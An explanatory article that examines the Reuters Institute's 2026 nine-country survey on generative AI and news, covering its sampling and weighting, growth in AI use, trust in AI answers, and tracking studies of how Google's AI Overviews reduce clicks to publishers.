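# The Reuters Institute's 2026 nine-country survey on generative AI and news

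## The survey and how to read its percentages

In late summer 2026, 38% of respondents to an international survey said they had used generative AI to get information in the previous week. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

Both figures come from the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, a survey of public opinion in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism is a research centre at the University of Oxford. "Generative AI" means software that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. The survey covers how people use generative AI in everyday life, what they expect it to do to society, and how they feel about its use in journalism.

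The report's subtitle, "From standalone tools to information infrastructure", sums up its argument. A standalone AI system is a product that people open on purpose, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. People also come across AI output while using other services, which the report calls incidental AI exposure. The most common example is the AI search answer, an AI-written response that a search engine shows with or above its list of links. Someone who has never opened a standalone system can therefore count as exposed to AI but not as a user of it. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that, through both routes, generative AI has become an information intermediary, or gateway, which is a service that stands between people and sources of information and shapes what reaches them.

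### Who carried it out, and when

Felix Simon, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher wrote the report. At the time of the previous edition, Simon was the institute's research fellow in AI and news, Fletcher was its director of research, and Nielsen was a professor at the University of Copenhagen with a second post at the institute. The polling company YouGov recruited the respondents and surveyed them online. According to *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025), YouGov supplied weighted data and tables that year, while the institute designed the questionnaire and interpreted the answers. The 2025 report credits the National Center for AI in Society in Denmark with supporting it, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation with the core funding of the wider project, AI and the Future of News. These credits may not apply to the 2026 report.

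The interviews reportedly ran from 14 August to 28 September 2026, so answers about what respondents did "in the last week" refer to a week in August or September. The institute had the report online by the end of October, and Simon's summary for Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers the news business, appeared on 10 November.

The interview dates come from fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), an entry in media researcher Fabio Giglietto's online reading notes. The entry is a secondhand source and contains at least one error, a citation that dates the report to 2012, but its percentages match Simon's wherever both report the same statistic. According to the entry, the report's authors used ChatGPT 6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 to help with analysis and drafting, and people reviewed the results.

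The 2026 survey is the third in a series. Fletcher and Nielsen wrote the first report, on an online survey in six countries, and Simon joined them for the second. The University of Oxford's *RISJ releases new report on how people are using AI* summarises the first report.

| Wave | Countries | Interviews | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, UK, US | 28 March to 30 April 2024 | 12,217 |
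| 2025 | The same six | 5 June to 15 July 2025 | 12,565 |
| 2026 | The same six, plus Australia, Finland and Norway | 14 August to 28 September 2026 | About 18,000 |

Each wave came a little over fourteen months after the previous one, so saying that AI use doubled "in a year" slightly overstates how fast it grew.

### From a panel of volunteers to a percentage

YouGov fills quotas from a panel of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires online. If women over 55 in a region make up a certain share of the population, YouGov keeps inviting them until they make up about the same share of the sample. In 2025 the quotas covered age group, gender, region and political leaning, and in 2026, according to fg-zettelkasten, they also covered education. The Reuters Institute's *Methodology* for the Digital News Report, its larger annual survey of news habits, gives an example of a political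 quota, which YouGov bases there on how people voted in the most recent national election.

The quotas never fill perfectly, so YouGov weights the answers. Suppose that people over 55 are 40% of a country's adults but only 36% of respondents. Each of their answers then counts as 40/36, or about 1.11 answers, and each younger person's answer counts as slightly less than one. YouGov takes its targets from censuses or industry-accepted figures. A published percentage is thus a share of weighted answers, about 2,000 of them in each country.

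Quotas and weights cannot turn volunteers into a random sample. In a random sample, researchers know every adult's chance of selection and can use it to calculate the margin of error, the range within which the result would usually fall if they repeated the survey many times. Nobody knows the chance that a particular Norwegian or Argentine joined a survey panel, so Simon and colleagues decline to give a conventional margin of error for any of their figures.

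The formula is still useful as a yardstick. Take the 24% of respondents who recalled seeing an AI label, a notice telling the audience that content was made with AI, wholly or in part. Suppose that a truly random sample of 2,000 people in one country had given that result. The usual 95% margin would be

1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 2,000) ≈ 0.019,

or about 1.9 percentage points either way. The true share would then probably lie somewhere between 22% and 26%. The authors' own rule of thumb sits close to this. They treat differences of 2 points or less as not meaningful, and as a rule they leave them out of the text. By that rule the 49% of Americans who use a standalone AI system every week and the 51% average for the six countries with past data are the same number.

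The rule is rough, and its strictness depends on the comparison. When one country's 2025 result is compared with its 2026 result, both samples of 2,000 carry random error. For a result around 24%, the margin on the difference is about 2.6 points, so a three-point change only just exceeds it. For the average of six countries, with some 12,000 people in each wave, the margin is about 1.1 points, so the rule is more cautious than it needs to be. Small groups have much larger margins. The 2025 sample included 1,214 people aged 18 to 24 across six countries, or roughly 200 per country, and a random sample of that size has a margin of about 7 points for a share near one half. Claims about young people in one country, or about the small minority there who get news from chatbots, therefore need larger differences to support them.

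Pooling all nine countries gives about 18,000 respondents, which reduces the random error on a 24% result to 0.6 points. The result could still be off by more than that if the panel differs from the public. Suppose 20% of the public had seen an AI label, but people who join online panels are more likely to notice such labels, so the panel gives 24%. A larger panel of the same kind would still give 24%, with a narrower margin that made the wrong answer look more certain.

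Simon and colleagues warn that online samples under-represent people who are not online, who tend to be older, less affluent and less formally educated, and that panels over-represent people who are well educated and socially and politically active. In their 2025 survey, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 used generative AI weekly, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over, and use was somewhat higher among the better educated. So the people the panel tends to miss probably use AI less than the people it reaches. Weighting corrects part of this bias by restoring the right proportion of older people, but a 70-year-old who fills in web surveys for YouGov may still differ from a 70-year-old who has no internet connection.

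The survey probably overstates AI use somewhat. It may also overstate goodwill towards AI, because Nielsen reports in *Politicians are increasingly intense use of genAI* that users are far more optimistic about the technology than people who never use it. If so, the 12% figure for people comfortable with fully AI-made news is more likely to be too high than too low.

Trends over time are more reliable than the percentages for any single year, because a bias that stays the same from year to year mostly cancels out when the years are compared. The education quota complicates this slightly. If YouGov added it in 2026, that year's sample probably includes more people with little schooling than earlier samples did, which would lower measured AI use. The survey would then slightly understate the growth in AI use.

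### Six countries or nine

Australia, Finland and Norway joined the survey only in 2026, so its trends cover just the six core countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. Adding the three newcomers to the 2026 average could change it even if nobody's habits had changed. For example, if the six core countries stood at 30% in both years and the newcomers stood at 45%, comparing last year's six-country average with this year's nine-country average would show a rise from 30% to 35%.

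Published figures do not always make clear which countries they cover. Simon gives the headline figure, the 38% who used AI for information, as "across countries" and compares it with 24% for 2025 and 11% for 2024, both of which are six-country averages. Abu-Fadel (2026) calls the 38% a nine-country figure in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, a trade article that AI drafted and editors revised. If she is right, the comparison mixes six-country and nine-country averages. But if use in the six core countries had stayed at 24%, Australia, Finland and Norway would have needed to average 66% to bring the nine-country figure to 38%. That is well above the 51% of people in the core countries who use any standalone system weekly. The rise is therefore real, though its exact size depends on which countries the 38% covers.

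Each country counts equally in these averages. The 2025 report gives weekly use of generative AI by country, so its averages can be checked. In 2024 the shares were 13% in the UK, 31% in the US, 16% in France, 15% in Denmark, 11% in Japan and 21% in Argentina. Their mean is 17.8%, which matches the published average of 18%. The 2025 shares, in the same order, were 28%, 36%, 27%, 34%, 26% and 51%. Their mean is 33.7%, and the published average is 34%. Pooling all the respondents would give almost the same results, because each country contributes about 2,000 people.

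In the nine-country average, Norway, with fewer than six million inhabitants, counts as much as the United States, with some 340 million. Denmark, Finland and Norway make up a third of the average and have around 17 million people combined. An average of countries describes the typical country on the list and keeps the United States from dominating the result. But "38% across countries" is an average of national percentages, not the share of all people in those countries who used AI in this way.

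The choice of weighting matters more in some years than in others. If the six core countries were weighted by rough population figures, average weekly use in 2024 would be about 23% rather than 18%, because the US was then well ahead of most of the others. In 2025 it would be about 33%, almost the same as the published 34%. The rise between the two waves is therefore 16 points with countries weighted equally, but only about 10 with weighting by population. Much of this difference comes from Argentina, where weekly use rose from 21% to 51%, and the US, which has over half the combined population and where use rose by only 5 points.

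The choice of countries also limits what the survey can show. Simon and colleagues describe the original six as high-income and upper-middle-income countries with a range of media systems, and the three additions are all wealthy. The results don't cover India, Nigeria or Brazil.

### What people can report about themselves

All the survey's figures are self-reported, and the authors acknowledge that this can introduce errors. People misremember what they did last week. They may also shade their answers towards what seems respectable, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. With AI, the direction of this bias is hard to guess, because some respondents may be embarrassed to admit relying on a chatbot and others to admit they have never tried one. Respondents may also understand a term such as "generative AI" differently from the people who wrote the question, or not know it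 at all. The authors tried to reduce these problems through careful wording and testing.

Incidental exposure is harder to measure with a survey than deliberate use. Most people will know whether they opened ChatGPT, but they may not notice an AI-written paragraph on a search page, or may not realise that AI wrote it. Others will mistake human writing for AI output. The first kind of error lowers the reported figure and the second raises it, and a survey alone cannot show which is more common. The reported share of people who saw AI output is therefore the share who remember seeing something they believed was AI output.

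Simon and colleagues accept that their numbers may sometimes disagree with tracking data, which record what people do on their devices. They defend the survey as evidence about practices across a whole population and about public opinion. The defence is convincing for opinion, since click logs can't show whether someone is comfortable with AI-made news. Where a tracking study exists, however, it is a better measure of behaviour.

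Some of the survey's questions are about what other people do, and the answers to these are beliefs. Nielsen recalls that in 2025, 40% of respondents thought politicians and political parties used generative AI always or often. Hardly any of them can have known, so the result is good evidence of politicians' reputation but not of how often politicians use AI.

Nielsen (2025), in *3 key findings from new report on generative AI use*, points out that questions about trust measure whether people trust an AI system or a search answer, not whether they should. A high trust score among users doesn't show that the answers are accurate, since users may not have checked them.

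## Using AI tools to get information

In the six core countries, the share of people who use a standalone AI system every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026. In 2025 Simon and colleagues asked about 13 named systems and counted anyone who had used at least one in the past week as a weekly user. According to the notes in fg-zettelkasten, daily use grew faster, from 7% to 16% and then 28%. Daily users therefore made up about 39% of weekly users in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, so AI use has become more regular as well as more common.

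ChatGPT remains the most popular system. According to fg-zettelkasten, its weekly use rose from 22% to 34% between 2025 and 2026, and use of Gemini, Copilot and Claude also grew. About two thirds of weekly AI users used ChatGPT in both years, so its use grew about as fast as weekly AI use overall. The average weekly user now uses about two systems.

The growth looks different from country to country. Simon gives a 2026 figure of 49% for the United States. Costa's 2026 article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, *Según Oxford, la Argentina lidera el boom del uso de la inteligencia*, gives 68% for Argentina, the highest of all. Given the average of 51%, the mean for the other four countries works out to about 47%.

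| Weekly use of any standalone system | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 21% | 51% | 68% |
| United States | 31% | 36% | 49% |
| Denmark, France, Japan and UK (mean) | 14% | 29% | about 47% |
| Six core countries (mean) | 18% | 34% | 51% |

In 2024 the United States was 13 points above the average. By 2026 it matched the average because the other countries had caught up. Argentina's growth slowed from 30 points to 17, while U.S. growth rose from 5 points to 13.

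Young people use AI the most, and in 2025 nearly all of the age gap came from ChatGPT. Simon said in the Reuters Institute's *How people are using generative AI, and what this means for news*, a podcast episode about that year's survey, that 47% of people aged 18 to 24 used ChatGPT weekly, compared with 9% of those aged 55 and over. This 38-point gap was almost as large as the 39-point gap for all systems together. In 2026, use was still higher among young people, and also among people with higher incomes, more education and more skilled jobs.

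At least three quarters of the latest rise in weekly AI use came from people over 24. People aged 18 to 24 made up about a tenth of the 2025 sample, and 59% of them already used AI weekly. Even if all of them had become weekly users by 2026, the average would have risen by only about 4 points, but it rose by 17.

Most people who use AI do not pay for it. According to fg-zettelkasten, 18% of people have paid access to an AI system, the same share as have paid access to news. They make up at most about a third of weekly AI users. The free versions may be less capable, so two people who both "use AI" may have quite different products in mind. Abu-Fadel notes that Simon connects this to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's argument that there is a widening gap between people's ideas of what language models can do, depending on how much exposure they have had to them.

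### How the numbers compare with other surveys

YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week, which is close to the mean of about 47% for the UK and the three other countries. But YouGov also recruited the Reuters Institute's respondents, so both surveys may overstate AI use in the same way.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, offers a more independent check. Pew normally recruits its panel from randomly selected home addresses, not from volunteers. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits* summarises Pew's 2026 survey of more than 5,000 American adults, in which 49% said they used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024.

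Pew's figure should be clearly higher than the 49% that Simon gives for the United States, not equal to it. His figure counts only people who used AI in the past week, whereas EMARKETER mentions no such limit for Pew's, and some people who use chatbots will not have opened one in a given week. The figures were also close in 2024, when Pew had 33% and the Reuters Institute's survey had 31% using AI weekly. The Reuters Institute asks about a long list of named systems, which may partly explain this because the list can help people remember using one and includes more than chatbots. It is more likely, though, that the institute's level for the United States is somewhat too high. Its estimate of growth is much better supported, since use rose 16 points over two years in Pew's surveys and 18 in the Reuters Institute's.

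A Swedish survey shows how much the wording of the question matters. In Insight Intelligence's *Svenska folket och AI 2026* (2026), 70% of Swedes said they used AI at least weekly, 14 points more than a year earlier, and 30% said they used it daily. Sweden is not one of the nine countries, though it borders Norway and Finland, and 70% would put it ahead of even Argentina, but the Swedish question evidently covers a much wider range of technology than chatbots. Weekly use has only doubled since the survey began in 2018, so about a third of Swedes must have said they used AI weekly some four years before ChatGPT existed.

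Simon also says that AI has spread faster than smartphones or the internet did, at least in the United States, and the dates support this. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, and a little under four years later 49% of Americans used AI weekly. Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007, and about four years later, in 2011, Pew found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone.

The size of AI's lead over smartphones and the internet depends on the starting date chosen for each and on what counts as adoption. Smartphones existed before the iPhone, and the internet existed for decades before most people could use it, so an earlier starting date makes the adoption of both look slower. The same applies to AI, because language models existed before ChatGPT. If weekly AI use in the United States is below 49%, as the Pew survey suggests, AI's lead over smartphones is also smaller.

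Cost matters more than any of this. A new smartphone owner had to buy a device and usually a data plan, and a household going online in the 1990s needed a computer and a connection. Someone trying ChatGPT needs at most a free account, on a phone they already own. AI has spread quickly partly because smartphones and the internet had spread first, so the speed of its adoption is a poor guide to whether it will matter as much as they did.

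### What people use it for

Getting information is the most common use of generative AI. The share of people who had used it for this in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. The American figure in 2026 was 35%. In 2024, more people used AI to create media, such as a poem or an email, than to get information. In 2025, 24% used it to get information and 21% to create media.

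The 38% figure is very probably a six-country average, although Abu-Fadel calls it a nine-country figure. Her article seems to be based only on Simon's summary, which does not specify how many countries the figure covers. According to fg-zettelkasten, the 2026 report limits its trend analysis to the six core countries. If the 38% is a six-country average, the rise from 24% compares the same countries.

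"Getting information" is a broad category, and the survey also asks about particular tasks. Simon has given the six-country results for both years.

| Task in the past week | 2025 | 2026 | As a share of information users, 2025 | As a share of information users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching a topic | 15% | 24% | 63% | 63% |
| Getting advice | 11% | 20% | 46% | 53% |
| Answering factual questions | 11% | 18% | 46% | 47% |

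The last two columns divide the share of people who did each task by the share who used AI for information at all, assuming that everyone who did a task also counts as using AI for information. The shares for the three tasks add up to well over the 38% who used AI for information, so many people did more than one. Only 9% used AI to get news.

The use of AI for research and factual questions grew in line with the whole category. Its use for advice grew faster, and more people now ask AI for advice than for facts. This matters for the idea of AI as an information intermediary, because AI is taking on some work that search engines never did well. People could already use a search engine to find out when a museum opens, but someone who asks whether to accept a job offer wants a judgement about their own situation. Before chatbots, they would more likely have gone to a friend, a professional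 or an online forum.

### Why people use it, and why they trust it

Users mostly cite convenience as their reason for using AI. Simon reports that 64% chose faster or easier answers, and 56% chose interactivity, meaning they can ask questions in ordinary language and carry on a conversation. Only 21% said that AI gives them more reliable information than other sources. These percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents could pick more than one reason, and choosing speed did not stop them from also choosing reliability.

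Across the nine countries, 75% of people who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, and 76% of those who had used it for advice trusted the advice. Few said they distrusted either. This high level of trust may seem odd, since reliability is rarely the reason people use AI.

Trust is high among users partly because people choose whether to keep using a chatbot. Suppose 100 people try one and half of them find it trustworthy. If 45 of the 50 who trust it keep using it, but only 15 of the 50 who don't, a survey would find that 45 of the 60 users, or 75%, trust the chatbot, even though only half of those who tried it did.

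The institute's Digital News Report shows a similar gap for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of people who actively use AI for news trust it. Among all respondents, 20% trust AI answers about news, according to The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. Some of this gap could arise because people come to trust a tool by using it, but a survey taken at one moment can't separate that effect from people choosing tools they already trust.

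The two questions also measure different things, because people can trust AI's answers enough to rely on them without thinking AI more reliable than the alternatives. For example, someone who considers ChatGPT and an encyclopaedia equally dependable may open ChatGPT because it takes ten seconds, and so have no reason to tick the box for reliability. If 75% of users trust AI's answers and 21% use it because it is more reliable, then at least about 54% trust it without giving reliability as a reason. This figure is approximate because the two percentages come from slightly different groups of users.

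Perfil's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a newspaper article from June, reports on a poll which found that 80% of Argentines use AI tools and 54% distrust the information these tools produce. If both percentages refer to the whole public, at least 34% of Argentines use AI tools and also distrust their information, which is more than two in five users. Simon, by contrast, found that only small minorities of users distrust it.

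The wording probably explains much of the difference. Perfil's figure concerns the information that AI produces in general, while the Reuters Institute asked people about answers they had sought for a particular purpose. Someone can think that AI gets a lot wrong and still trust its explanation of how to descale a kettle. The 80% may also include people who use AI only now and then. Insight Intelligence found a similar pattern in Sweden, where the share of people who trust the information AI gives them rose by 18 points in a year, while attitudes to AI became more negative than in any earlier edition. The 75% therefore describes how people feel about answers they asked for, not their general confidence in AI.

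### AI agents

Most people use these systems to ask questions. Far fewer use AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a person's behalf, such as comparing flights and then booking one. Simon reports that 67% of respondents across the nine countries had not used an agent in the past week, while 14% had used one for a real task and 13% had only experimented with one.

Simon fairly concludes that agents have not reached the mainstream, but 14% of people using them in a single week is not a tiny number. In 2024, only 18% of people in the six core countries used any standalone AI system weekly. The Swedish survey's result is similar to Simon's. In Sweden, 26% of people said they use agents, while 27% in the nine countries had used or tried one.

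The results of both surveys depend on what respondents think "agent" means. Some may call an ordinary chatbot an agent, while others may have asked ChatGPT to do something that involved searching, reading and filling in a form without realising that this counted. The split between real tasks and experiments helps a little to separate regular users from people who were just curious, but it is still unclear what either group was using.

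### What people say they use less

People who use AI for information say they now use search engines and news less, with a larger drop for search. Simon takes this point from his co-author Nielsen, who argues that AI is replacing some of the use of search engines as well as some of what news sites offer. The larger drop for search is plausible because people describe using AI to research topics and check facts, which is what search engines are for, while few use it for news.

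However, the answers have several weaknesses as evidence of replacement. "Less" can mean any amount, so someone who has gone from twenty searches a day to eighteen can truthfully give the same answer as someone who has stopped searching altogether. People also have to work out why their habits changed, or at least remember that they did, and answering a series of questions about AI may make them quick to see its influence. AI users are also younger than average, and might have started reading less news anyway for other reasons. A stronger test would follow the same people before and after they took up AI, and compare them with similar people who never did.

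Records of computer use show much less change. Datos, a company that collects browsing data, and SparkToro, a market research firm, found that traditional search made up about 10% of desktop use in the United States in the last quarter of 2025, the same as a year earlier, according to Tubefilter (2026). In its next report, covering the year to March 2026, Datos described search as flat to slightly declining, according to MediaPost. AI tools still accounted for less than 2% of desktop visits in the United States and Europe, according to PPC Land's coverage of that report.

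These data miss a good deal, since they leave out phones and end five months before the Reuters Institute's interviews began. They are also compatible with what AI users say. Suppose that half of the 38% who get information from AI have cut their searching by a fifth, and that everyone else searches as before. If AI users used to search about as much as other people, total searching would fall by

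0.38 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.038,

or just under 4%. Nearly one person in five could honestly report searching less, and the total would still look flat to slightly declining.

Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* argues more firmly that AI is adding to search, not replacing it. The company, which sells web traffic data, found that 95% of ChatGPT users also used Google in September 2025, and the same share did in May 2026. It reasons that this overlap would shrink if people were switching. But the overlap shrinks only when someone stops using Google completely. A person who used to search thirty times a week and now searches twice still counts as a Google user. The figure therefore rules out mass abandonment of Google, but not the partial shift that people describe in the survey.

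For news publishers, the bigger change has been the fall in traffic from search. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports figures from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers around the world. Page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots as a whole still supplied less than 1% of referrals. Total page views fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which could reflect a quieter year for elections.

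Over roughly the same period, Americans spent about as much of their desktop time on search as before, so people leaving Google for chatbots can't explain most of a 34% fall in the visits Google sends to publishers. More likely, people still search but click through to publishers less often, possibly because the search page now shows them an AI-written answer.

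## AI answers inside search engines

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes how Google produces AI Overviews, its AI-written search answers. Google's usual ranking system finds web pages that match the query. A custom version of Google's Gemini model then writes a summary using text from those pages, and Google links to some of them as sources. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model draw on relevant text as well as its training, though it can still get that text wrong.

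According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), the median AI summary was 67 words long, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

Google shows AI Overviews without users having to request them, when its systems predict that one will add something to the ordinary results. It does not publish the exact criteria. Pew found AI summaries on 8% of searches of one or two words, 53% of those with ten words or more, and 60% of those beginning with a question word such as "why". A search for "boiler pressure" will therefore probably return only links, while "why does my boiler lose pressure overnight" will more likely than not return an AI answer as well.

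Search matters so much for incidental exposure because Google accounted for 92% of all AI search traffic in August 2025, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026). ChatGPT and six other AI systems shared the remaining 8%.

### How many people see AI answers

In 2026, 57% of respondents said they had seen or engaged with AI answers or summaries in search during the past week. According to fg-zettelkasten, 25% of respondents to the same survey encountered AI on their devices, and 21% in social or messaging apps. The three groups overlap, so the shares can't be added.

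In 2025, an average of 54% of respondents across six countries said they had seen AI answers in search, 27% said they had not, and 19% said they didn't know. The share who had seen them ranged from 70% in Argentina to 29% in France, with 64% in the UK and 61% in the United States. As far as Simon and colleagues knew, Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews in France when the survey took place. The average for the other five countries was about 59%.

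Exposure through search rose by only 3 points in a year, while weekly use of standalone systems rose by 17 points. Some of the rise in search exposure may come from the change in countries, since the 57% may be a nine-country average. But the small rise is misleading, because a yes-or-no question about a whole week doesn't capture an increase from one AI answer to ten.

AI answers seem to have become much more frequent. Pew found them on 18% of Google searches in March 2025, and *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found them on 42% in January and February 2026. Both studies covered the United States, but with different kinds of participants. If every search were equally likely to produce an AI answer, someone who made five searches in a week would have had a 63% chance of seeing at least one at the earlier rate (1 − 0.82⁵) and a 93% chance at the later one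 (1 − 0.58⁵). In practice, the likelihood varies between searches, and someone who only types the names of websites may rarely see an AI answer. Still, where AI Overviews are available, 57% is probably too low.

People also pay little attention to AI answers in search results. Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews from some participants for two weeks, and over 95% of that group either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. The Reuters Institute survey relies on people remembering whether they saw such answers.

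### What people say about clicking and trust

In 2025, Simon and colleagues asked people who had seen AI answers how often they clicked through to the sources. Of these, 33% said always or often, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. Nearly 40% of those aged 18 to 24 said they did so always or often, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over.

Half of those who had seen AI answers trusted them, and 20% distrusted them. The UK was the most sceptical country, with 40% trusting and 32% distrusting them. Overall trust was well below the 75% recorded in 2026 among people who used AI to answer factual questions. The gap may partly reflect the different years and questions, but search engines also show AI answers to people who would never choose to open a chatbot.

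In written comments explaining their trust, many respondents mentioned speed and convenience, or the amount of material AI can draw on. Several described the answers as roughly right, which Simon and colleagues compare to "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough. For health, politics and other subjects where a mistake could have serious consequences, many said they used the AI answer as a starting point and checked it elsewhere. The comments do not show what share of people check.

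Among people who trusted AI answers, 46% said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. We would expect the opposite if people clicked mainly to check the answers. Simon and colleagues suggest that people may use the links to read further, or that those who click come to trust the answers because they match the sources. Doubters may also skip the AI answer and go straight to the ordinary results.

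### What people do

Pew's study used the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to install tracking software. It covered 68,879 different Google searches from March 2025. Pew ran each search again in April to see whether it produced an AI summary, then looked at which page the person had visited next.

People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

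Re-running the searches weeks later introduced some error, because a page that had a summary in April may not have had one in March. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the true difference could be larger. A more serious problem is that AI summaries appear on particular kinds of search. Someone who asks how tall a mountain is may want only a number and might not have clicked anything even without a summary.

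Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tried to address this using the same data. Their statistical model adjusts for each query's length and form and each person's general tendency to click. For short keyword searches, the odds of clicking a result were roughly half as high when an AI Overview appeared (e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51). The difference was smaller for longer queries. The researchers do not claim that AI Overviews caused the difference, since the searches may have differed in ways the model does not capture.

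Agarwal and Sen's experiment is better evidence of causation. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. They randomly assigned 396 of them to a control group that used Google as normal, and 374 to a group for which the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space.

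On searches that would normally produce an AI Overview, the control group made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 in the group without AI Overviews, so AI Overviews reduced clicks by about 38%. On other searches, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if AI Overviews were the only difference between them.

| Measure | With an AI answer | Without | Relative difference |
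|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: visits leading to a click on a result or cited source | 9% | 15% | −40% |
| Pew: visits after which the person stopped browsing | 26% | 16% | +63% |
| Agarwal and Sen: outside clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 | −38% |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no outside click | 72% | 54% | +33% |

The two studies report very different levels of clicking, partly because Pew recorded only the next page someone visited, while Agarwal and Sen counted every click from a search to an outside site. But the relative fall in clicks is almost the same in both. Agarwal and Sen revised their paper in June 2026, changing their figure for the fall to 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

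Nearly all of the effect came from searches with the AI Overview at the top of the page, which made up over 80% of searches that had an Overview. When the extension removed it from these searches, clicks rose from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. Removing an Overview lower on the page made no difference. But Google chooses the position, so the searches with a lower Overview may be of a different kind.

The experiment covered only desktop users of one browser, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The result could differ on phones. Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may not display any sources until the user taps "Show more".

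### Why the survey and the tracking data differ

Simon and colleagues describe their results as broadly in line with Pew's. That is true only in the sense that both show many people not clicking. Suppose that the 33% who say they always or often click the links actually do so one time in five, that nobody else ever does, and that everyone searches equally often. People would then click a source on

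0.33 × 0.20 = 0.066,

or nearly 7% of visits. Pew measured 1%, and one time in five is already a generous reading of "often".

The wording of the question probably explains much of this. The question was how often people "click through to the source of the information", and someone who read the AI answer and then clicked an ordinary result below it could reasonably count that. Pew's combined figure for both kinds of click is 9%, which is compatible with the estimate. Pew also checked only the first three sources in each summary, so it missed some clicks on the rest.

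Memory is likely to push the survey answers up as well, because a search that leads to an interesting article is easier to recall than a quick search for a date, and people make many quick searches. Social desirability bias probably adds to this, since checking sources sounds responsible.

*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British study that the polling company Ipsos carried out for the AOP, an association of online publishers. In it, 34% of people said they would click at least one media link on a Google page with an AI Overview. That is almost the same as the Reuters Institute's 33%, but the two surveys could agree because people overstated their clicking in both. The AOP estimated that AI Overviews reduce people's propensity to click by 18%, which is less than half of Agarwal and Sen's estimate, even though publishers have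 an interest in a high number.

### What publishers lose

AI Overviews affect only the searches that show them, so total traffic falls by less than 38%. In Agarwal and Sen's data, the 42% of searches with an AI Overview brought 0.38 clicks each, and the rest brought about 0.63. Without AI Overviews, those 42% would have brought 0.61 each. Average clicks per search therefore fell from about 0.62 to 0.52, or roughly 16%. They would fall further if Google showed AI Overviews more often.

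That is about half the 34% drop in page views from Google Search that Chartbeat measured for publishers during 2025. The comparison is loose because Google already showed some AI Overviews at the start of that year and Chartbeat's figures include phones. But it suggests that AI Overviews explain a large part of the drop, though probably not all of it, because many searches ended without a click before AI came along. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 led to no click on an outside website. In the experiment, about half of searches without an AI Overview also ended that way.

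Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. AI Overviews can't explain the first two years of that decline because Google only introduced them in 2024.

A publisher that loses a visit loses more than the advertising income from one page. In an article about their experiment, Agarwal and Sen point out that visits also bring in subscribers, show publishers what their readers want, and help readers remember the brand. Someone who gets the facts from an AI Overview may remember only that they found them on Google. If Google paid publishers for each citation, the money could replace some advertising income, but the publisher would still know nothing about the reader and could not offer them a subscription.

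In a Reuters Institute survey published in January 2026, news executives predicted on average that search traffic would fall by more than 40% over three years. A fall of 40% works out at about 16% a year, which is slower than the decline Chartbeat had just recorded. The AOP study found that referrals to leading British publishers fell by 7.1% on average in the first half of 2025. A gloomier forecast, in a companion to Reeves's article, is that these publishers' Google search traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027.

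As Thubron notes in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, Google has long maintained that AI Overviews don't take clicks away from websites. The company also argues that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, because people who still visit a site after reading a summary are more interested in it.

If the second argument is right, more valuable visits could in principle make up for fewer clicks. After a 38% fall in clicks, publishers would break even if each remaining visit were worth about 61% more (1 ÷ 0.62). Agarwal and Sen looked for such a gain in how long people stayed on the sites they visited and how often they left at once, and found no difference between the groups. People with AI Overviews also did not make up for fewer clicks per search by searching more often. Two weeks may be too short for search habits to change, so Google could still be right that better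 answers lead people to search more in the long run, but the experiment clearly contradicts its claim about clicks per search.

Google's own income seems safe so far. Clicks on sponsored links did not change measurably, though the researchers warn that they could have missed a small effect. Participants without AI Overviews rated their search experience as highly as the control group did. This seems at odds with the survey, in which people praised AI answers for their speed. People may value the few seconds they save but not miss them when no AI Overview appears.

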